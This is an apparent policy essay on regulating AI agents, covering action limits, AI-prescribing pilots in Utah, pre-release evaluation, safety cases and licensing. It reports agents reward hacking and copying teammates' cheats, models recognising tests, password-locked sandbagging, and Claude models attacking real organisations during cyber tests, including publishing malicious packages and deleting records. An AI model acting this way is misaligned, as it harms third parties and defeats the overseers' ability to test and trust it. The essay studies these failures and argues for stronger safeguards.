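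A fixed limit on actions would interrupt long turns repeatedly, and the problem would grow as agents took on longer tasks. Suppose an agent acts every five seconds, so that it reaches a limit of 12 actions in one minute. The median turn would end before then, and most users would never notice the rule, but a 45-minute turn would stop 44 times. Raising the limit by one action a month would only double it in a year, from 12 to 24. If METR's trend continued, the length of tasks that agents can complete would grow about tenfold in the same year, making the limit steadily more burdensome for the largest jobs.

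Meanwhile, a fixed limit on the number of actions would become looser for small tasks. METR says agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, for example by writing a program in one go where a person would write it in many small steps. As models improve, an agent can do more within the same 12 actions, including more damage. A regulator that fixed a number in law would have to revise it several times a year, and couldn't work out the right number from Anthropic's durations. Permissions for particular tools don't become outdated in this way, because the claims server is just as important however many actions the agent takes to reach it.

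### Do people examine what they approve?

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

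That's plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. In 17% of interruptions, users stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, which has little to do with catching a dangerous action. Among outside customers, human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

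None of these figures measures attention, because Anthropic's counts of approvals and interruptions don't show whether someone read a request carefully before approving it. This is a serious gap in the case for action limits, since every version of them depends on a human who says yes or no for a reason. A regulator could fill the gap by having deployers mix a few obviously faulty requests in with the real ones and record how many the approver catches. Airport security services run a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

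Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather they ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells the agent, but it is probably right about long tasks, since an engineer who gets 44 approval requests in 45 minutes won't give the last one much thought. However, compliance with Anthropic's alternative would be harder to check, because an inspector can easily tell whether an approval took place but not whether someone was "in a position" to intervene.

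Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these pauses and sought approval before acting in 11%, but most of the pauses weren't safety checks. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A regulator can welcome these pauses without counting them as a control, since the model that might make the mistake also decides when to ask.

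All this makes it hard to write a level of autonomy into a rule. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels, from a user who operates the agent to one who only observes it. A Claude Code user can move most of the way along that scale by changing one setting. Anthropic describes autonomy as something the model, the user and the product jointly produce. A rule could therefore fix a level only if the deployer also locked the setting. Mitchell and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Anthropic cites, would at least rule out the top of the scale, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy.

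### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a patient pays a $4.99 subscription, answers health questions and uploads photos of their face. The system analyses the photos and recommends a treatment, and the prescription goes to the patient or a pharmacy. Patients check in weekly, and those who don't improve move to a human clinician.

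Supervision loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For about the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week.

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but the state waived parts of its rules for this purpose. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the waiver to twelve months and to the services in the company's proposal. All parties must sign any change to that proposal. The company sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and their outcomes. However, a state can't waive federal law, and the law professor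 Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review first.

The scheme is feasible because the system's actions are so limited. It chooses among preapproved topical treatments for adults with mild to moderate acne, and decisions about any other kind of drug go to a clinician. The cases are therefore similar, so how the system handles the first 100 patients is evidence of how it will handle the 101st. Physicians already know how to judge each decision. One patient's prescription doesn't affect the next patient's, so errors don't compound as they can in a long sequence of actions.

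Even so, the evidence is modest. By the 3/n formula, 100 prescriptions without a serious error are consistent with an error rate of 3%, and 600 with a rate of 0.5%. Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If clinicians disagreed with 4% in the second stage, about 20 patients would receive a prescription that a clinician might have written differently, before anyone reviewed it. This risk is tolerable for a face cream because a patient can stop using it.

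The weekly sample finds errors slowly. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, two of them are wrong, and a physician checks 20. The chance of catching at least one wrong prescription is about 19% in the first week and rises to 88% over ten weeks. Sampling like this will eventually find a recurring fault. It would probably miss a single disastrous action, and even if it caught one, it would be too late to prevent the harm.

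ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL describe the stages by numbers of patients, which measure experience rather than success. Another Utah pilot also tests performance. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medication, and physicians review its first 250 renewals before they reach the pharmacy. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that the physicians must agree with more than 98% of these, which allows at most four disagreements, before the next 1,000 can be reviewed after they reach the pharmacy. This is a better requirement than a number of patients, but like any approval rate, it could be met by physicians who approved every renewal without reading it.

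The pilots have also met resistance. The Utah Department of Commerce's earlier *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, with a company called Doctronic, covers only prescription renewals and excludes controlled drugs and changes to treatment. Utah's Medical Licensing Board nevertheless called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. For the Nolla pilot, the state included board members in the planning.

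A general-purpose agent would lack most of what makes the Utah scheme work. The maintenance agent's first 100 approved actions might include 60 file reads, 30 test runs, nine emails and one installation. Reviewers would then have a decent record of it reading files but almost none of it installing updates. No single reviewer could judge everything such an agent might do for a large company, from changing a database to answering a lawyer. The insurer could make the agent as narrow as Nolla's, but would then lose the flexibility it paid for.

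A compromise is to widen autonomy one permission at a time. An engineer could approve each of the first 100 installations on the test machine, review the next 500 after they happen, and then check only a sample of later ones, while the claims server stayed behind a checkpoint throughout. At 200 bug reports a month, each needing one installation, the first two stages would take three months. This keeps the part of Osogami's idea that works best, that autonomy should grow with an agent's record, but drops the assumption that one number can describe a whole agent.

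### Cheating that spreads between agents

All of these controls monitor one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on what happens when agents can see each other's work, with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Vaid counted each model session that submitted work as one agent, and most agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

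Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that passed the faulty test.

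Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous code and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round the file was empty, but 33% of agents cheated. He traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the file as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

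Agents often cheated even after a reviewer had caught earlier cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 34% still cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid offers two explanations, each of which fits some of the results: the label on an earlier submission acts as permission, and rejected code still shows the next agent a method that passes the test.

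Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the record marked a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

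These results come from an artificial setting. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The results also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But the effect extended beyond gpt-5.6-luna. In the older gpt-4.1, a single accepted example raised cheating from 9% to 86%.

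Limits on single agents would not have caught any of this. Each agent had a narrow action space of five tools (to list, read and write files, run the visible tests and submit its work) and a short autonomy limit of 20 tool calls, and the agents cheated within both. The cheating spread when one agent read a file, a harmless action that a regulator might not count. Osogami's action graph would at least link the agents, and a cap on its size would restrict how many could influence each other. But the cap would not distinguish cheating from honest work, since both can take the same number of actions.

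A regulator that approved gpt-5.6-luna after testing it alone would have seen the 7% but not the 94%. Vaid recommends evaluating models while they can see other agents' graded work. He also suggests that a system should label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before then. If the insurer's three agents shared a file of past repairs, it might be most valuable to require approval when a repair is added to that file.

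## What can evaluation before release establish?

Vaid found that a test's result can depend on whether agents work alone or in teams. In every pre-deployment evaluation, testers also decide which harm to look for, what task might reveal it, how hard to push the model, and what the result means for risk. A test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026 illustrates each of these choices.

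### From a threat to a judgement of risk

Testers first choose a threat. AISI chose a cyberattack carried out entirely by AI. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers much the same threat. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It also gives that rating to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only the goal. Writing the threshold down in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

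The next step is to build a task, and AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. An earlier range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, weak defences and a route that its designers planted. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The newer range, "Zero Energy", imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models tested on it started with network access but no login. They had to take control of the research department's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

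Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, as a determined attacker would, which researchers call elicitation. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and let them work for a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions.

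AISI had switched the safeguards off, so this test did not measure how well they work. Evaluators have to test them separately, usually with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI ran its own set of cyber jailbreaks and found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The last step is to judge the risk from these results, and that judgement depends heavily on the test conditions. Zorz lists AISI's caveats. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected inner services without first breaking into the outer machines.

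AISI still believes the result supports a "Critical" rating for both models. That seems reasonable, since the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, given only a single goal. But the router error is an important weakness, because it spared the models part of the work that breaking into a hardened network is supposed to require. The insurer can infer from 12 successful runs that a skilled attack may now cost less than a day of a consultant's time, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra would get into its own network.

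### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Zero Energy is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. A behaviour test measures what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, and a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the model's protections. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The insurer's maintenance agent, for example, might be able to break into a network and never attempt it unasked, yet still follow a stranger's instruction hidden in a bug report.

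In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a behaviour test that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

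OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large are useful to anyone choosing a model, but small ones are harder to interpret because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. If that scenario resembled software maintenance, the insurer would have a serious problem even with the model that cheated least.

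Behaviour tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it acted more as its developer intended, and that it was better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a separate pre-release test in which GPT-6 Astra, given a cybersecurity exercise, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. These included supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software that the victim installs.

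Both findings could be correct. AISI examined one unusual situation and had turned off the filters designed to block such attacks, while OpenAI drew its conclusion from a broader set of tests. But a regulator that saw only one set of results would misjudge the model.

Safeguard tests usually measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan puts this at 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. But an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4% each would give about an even chance of at least one success. The developer might close the account before an attempt succeeds, which is a good reason to test the account monitoring along with the model. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants in a public contest it ran with AISI in spring 2025 made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and about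 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

### How a safety case joins the results

A safety case is meant to explain whether a system is safe enough to use, which a list of scores doesn't do. It is a structured argument in which each claim rests on evidence. In an early attempt published in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible".

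The August 2026 version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is much longer and divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first, about capability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers. The next three, about behaviour, are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that misalignment appearing only in particular contexts has low expected harm. Two more concern safeguards, such as monitoring and restrictions on what the models can reach inside the company. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that it is unlikely that anyone deliberately gave the models hidden aims.

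This structure lets a reader see which claims the argument depends on most. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its behaviour matters less. As it becomes more capable, the argument has to rely more on claims about its behaviour and safeguards, which are harder to prove.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its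 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety case that depends on limited capabilities has to be made again for each new model, because capabilities can improve quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. If Anthropic's next models improve as much, METR's main reason for agreeing will no longer hold, and METR found the remaining reasons inadequate.

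METR has also assessed Anthropic's conclusions separately from its arguments in reviews of another risk, that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which a regulator reading only the "low risk" conclusion would have missed.

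### Who runs the tests, and what can they see?

Developers can test a model earliest and have the most access, including to every version of the model, the records of its training and the staff who built it. To find out how often its models had reached the internet during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which few outsiders could do. But developers also profit from releases, and they choose which tests to run and publish.

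Outside evaluators have less at stake in a release, though one that a developer pays may worry about losing the next contract. Many bring specialist skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes work with OpenAI in which the security company set the model 226 hacking challenges on real systems. It solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. What evaluators can see and publish depends on their agreement with the developer, and METR's arrangements with Anthropic show how much this can vary:

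| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 review of the misalignment argument | The internal version of the risk report only | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| November 2026 assessment of AI's effect on research speed | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

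The November terms come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers' work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. According to Akinai's Japanese news report on METR's staff-level access at Anthropic (2026), six METR staff have been able since October to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team.

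Deeper access meant that METR knew far more in November than in October, but also that its readers could check less of the reasoning themselves. A government evaluator with a legal duty of confidentiality could read the redacted evidence and judge it on the public's behalf.

Government bodies also have no product to sell, and they can use the state's knowledge of real attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of Zero Energy. Developers have given AISI models with their safeguards off, and AISI received GPT-6 Astra before its release. But government testers can be late. AISI published the Zero Energy results on December 1, 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Whether a regulator should be able to delay a release until it has such results is a question for licensing.

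Evaluation before release needs more than one tester. The developer should test throughout training, an outside evaluator should check the safety case with access to the underlying evidence, and a government body should run the tests that need secret information or that a developer has reason to avoid.

### Why is a clean result weaker evidence than a bad one?

Evaluation can show that a model is able to break into a network, but failed attempts don't show that it is unable to. Twelve failures in 12 runs would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 22%, which would be high enough for a criminal who can afford several attempts at $168 each. More runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't help if something about the test caused the failures.

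A model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time. Humans did better, at 92%. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour in response, but evaluators now treat this possibility as a practical problem. Anthropic warns in its August risk report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that test recognition could weaken assessments of alignment.

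If models can tell when they are being evaluated, it can be unclear why a newer model behaves better in a test. After Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in a cybersecurity test, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models did better, but they disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated.

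Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated copy of an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure doesn't show whether they would be more careful in the real world or would wrongly state that it was simulated too.

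Testers may also underestimate a model's capabilities. Zorz reports AISI's warning that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve on AISI's results. Later versions of a model can also be stronger. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain that difference, but the newer version also solved an industrial range that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

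Evaluation before release can also miss risks from tools that a deployer adds later. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's study of AI hacking, argues that testing a model by itself understates the risk, because the danger comes from the model together with its software, tools and autonomy. The consultancy sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in alarming its readers, but it is right on this point. The maintenance agent, for example, has email, so testing its model without email could not show whether the agent would leak a password that way.

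Tests can still prove that a danger exists. Before December, someone could reasonably doubt that an AI system could take over a well-defended network without help. After 23 successful runs, the remaining doubts are much narrower, such as whether it could take over a network with active defenders. A bad result like this can justify action by itself, but a safety case needs more than a clean result.

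Worrying results need checking too, since a model can appear more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. The US government's testers at CAISI found similar behaviour in their agent tests, including agents that came across the solutions and agents that gamed the grading. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts, or search them with software, before treating a success as proof of ability.

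### When the test itself causes harm

A realistic hacking test needs a model that is good at hacking and has its safeguards off. If the test environment is not properly sealed, the model can attack real people. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that this had happened to three organisations. In September, the company reported a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

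The four incidents involved seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All the exercises came from one outside partner. According to the exercise instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that concerns Anthropic most. It set out to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to register, so it tried to find money for a phone number it could use to get one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to get into a real security company's database.

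Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified the accounts as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from various points. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

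Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It later concluded that the models were also at fault. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but mostly acted the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the behavior and no goals beyond the assigned exercise, so this looks like recklessness rather than deliberate scheming.

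AISI also had an incident, but in its case the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

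These incidents expose several weaknesses in evaluation as a form of regulation. The harm came during testing, so a rule that takes effect at release would have come too late, and it might never apply to an internal research model. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no permitted solution. It also took about eight months to disclose the January incident, because nobody noticed it at the time and a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed it.

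A legal duty to test should therefore include rules for testing safely. Testers can disconnect the environment from the internet, confirm the disconnection themselves, and watch the run as it happens. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. Action limits would also help, since a human checkpoint before any upload to a public site would have interrupted Mythos 5 before it published the package.

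Safer tests can be less informative, however. In its September study of GPT-6 Astra, AISI had other AI models simulate the entire exercise, so none of the attacks could reach anyone. But a capable model may find it easier to tell that it is being tested in a simulation than on a real network. A sealed copy of a real network reduces this problem, but it takes more work to build, and people can make mistakes when sealing it.

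### Testing the maintenance agent

The small software firm that built the insurer's agent can't build anything like Zero Energy, but it doesn't need to. It can read published results for the underlying model and assume the worst about the model's hacking ability. It can then spend its own effort testing the agent as the insurer will use it, with the same tools and permissions, on a sealed copy of the insurer's servers that contains invented customer records.

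The firm could test the agent's behaviour by giving it a repair that is impossible within its permissions. A good agent would stop and tell the engineer, while a reckless one might search the code for an administrator's password. The Anthropic incidents suggest that this is a better test than another hundred repairs that the agent can complete. The firm should repeat the test with the shared file of past repairs in place and a cheat planted in it, to see whether the agent copies the cheat.

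To test the safeguards, the firm could hide an instruction to email out a password in each of 300 bug reports. If the agent ignores all 300, the true failure rate could still be 1% per report by the 3/n formula, and an attacker who sent 100 such reports would then have a 63% chance of getting the password. If the agent obeys even one, the firm knows the attack can work. Either way, the firm should still restrict the agent to emailing only the engineer on duty.

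The results apply only to the version the firm tested. The frontier developer may update the model, or the insurer may connect the agent to its customer database so it can answer questions about claims. The firm would then have to repeat the tests, because 300 clean runs without access to that database are poor evidence of what the agent will do with it.

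## How would a licensing regime decide which systems may be released?

Under a licensing law, OpenAI could not have released GPT-6.2 Astra until a regulator had seen evidence such as the Zero Energy results and approved the release.

A licensing requirement also determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. The developer has to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, so the model stays off the market while its safety is in doubt. Without the requirement, the developer could release it unless the government found a reason to stop it.

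Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that a regulator's power to veto a release changes how firms behave long before the regulator uses it. Firms test more because the regulator's standard is probably higher than their own. Most of the cost comes from those tests rather than the regulator's decision. A firm that will apply again also has a reason to behave well and keep the regulator's trust. That reason should be strong in AI, where a developer that lost this trust could fall behind its rivals within months.

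### What needs the licence?

A government could require a licence for a training run, a finished model, the company that builds it or the organisation that uses it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares frontier training runs to rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, which also need approval in advance. The developer would submit a safety case before training began. Governments could enforce the rule by letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. The drawback is that the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

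If the licence covers the finished model, the regulator can judge test results instead, but it has to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new one. Licensing the company is quicker, because one decision covers many models, but a careful company can still build a dangerous model. Licensing the deployer would bring the insurer's own tools and permissions under review, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that deployers may have less expertise and money than developers, and lack access to much of what the developer knows about the model.

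Much of this debate goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which considered licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. They warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, which is a good reason to check a model more than once. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, since licensing can favour large firms.

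### One design, step by step

*Certified Safe* describes a regime with one licence for the training run and another for the finished model. The regime adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft, and a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" would run it.

The process starts at the planning stage, when the developer discusses its ideas with the regulator and reports how much computation it intends to use. Only models that would use more than 10^26 operations, a level no known model had reached in 2024, continue through the process. The regulator could make an exception for a smaller model with an unusual design.

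Next, the developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training data, the schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks these predictions, which determine how much security the developer needs. The developer pays for unnecessary security if it overestimates the model's capabilities and risks a pause in training if it underestimates them.

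Training takes several months, and the regulator uses that time to compare the model with the predictions. If the model is already among the best in the world a third of the way through, the board can stop the run. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer agree on a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and a plan of tests to show that the model meets each one.

In aviation these requirements are precise. A two-engine aircraft that has climbed to 400 feet after take-off must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and it set 32 for the giant Airbus A380.

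After training, the developer runs the tests and argues from the results that the model meets every requirement. The regulator gets full access to the model, including its weights. It repeats a sample of the tests without telling the developer which ones, and adds some of its own. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower licence, such as one covering only trusted users.

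An approved developer receives a certificate that lists the permitted forms of deployment, and any other deployment is illegal. The developer must report incidents, accept inspections and repeat some tests as new ways of using models appear. The regulator can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

The list of requirements is the weakest part of this design. Engineers can measure how steeply an aircraft climbs, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model will pursue its own aims when it isn't being monitored. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list and proving that a model meets it both need significant further work.

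A licensing authority might believe that a model is probably safe but that its developer has not shown this, which was METR's view of Anthropic's risk report. The authority would then face an awkward choice between refusing the model and approving it anyway.

Developers could also cheat. A company might win approval for one model and secretly deploy another, or use an unapproved model internally. Researchers have built "password-locked" models that perform below their actual ability until someone enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned about the devices in 2015 from an employee who defied supervisors' instructions. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers.

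### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

When *Certified Safe* came out in 2024, US commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That record is partly due to pilot training and air traffic control. It also excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019.

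Drug regulators step in well before they decide whether to approve a drug. After testing a new compound in the laboratory and on animals, a company needs the FDA's permission to give it to people. Trials usually start with a small group to check for toxicity, then move on to larger groups of patients, and can take as long as a decade in total. The closest equivalent for AI would be permission to release a model to a few hundred users, followed by a decision on whether to release it to everyone else.

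Nuclear power is a better comparison for dangers that arise before release. A company needs permission both to build a reactor and to operate it, as Mark and Scher note in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). Reactors must also include features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest that the AI equivalents are keeping a model off outside networks and preventing its weights from leaking. But nuclear power is the usual example of approval rules that hold back an industry. It is unclear how much of its decline in the United States is due to regulation, because electricity generation as a whole also stagnated.

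Carpenter and Ezell asked what makes approval work for drugs, and whether frontier AI has the same features. A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can combine results from thousands of patients who took the same thing. They know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have good statistics on them. Companies find it hard to hide trials that involve hospitals and outside scientists, or to sell an unapproved drug when insurers won't pay for it. There are also few enough companies for regulators to oversee.

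Frontier AI has some of these features. Training is expensive, needs large data centres that are hard to hide, and is mostly done by a few known companies. But unlike a molecule, a model can change, because a developer can retrain it and a deployer can add new software around it. Someone can also steal and use an abandoned model, while an abandoned drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. And a foreign developer can ignore the rules of a country where its model causes harm.

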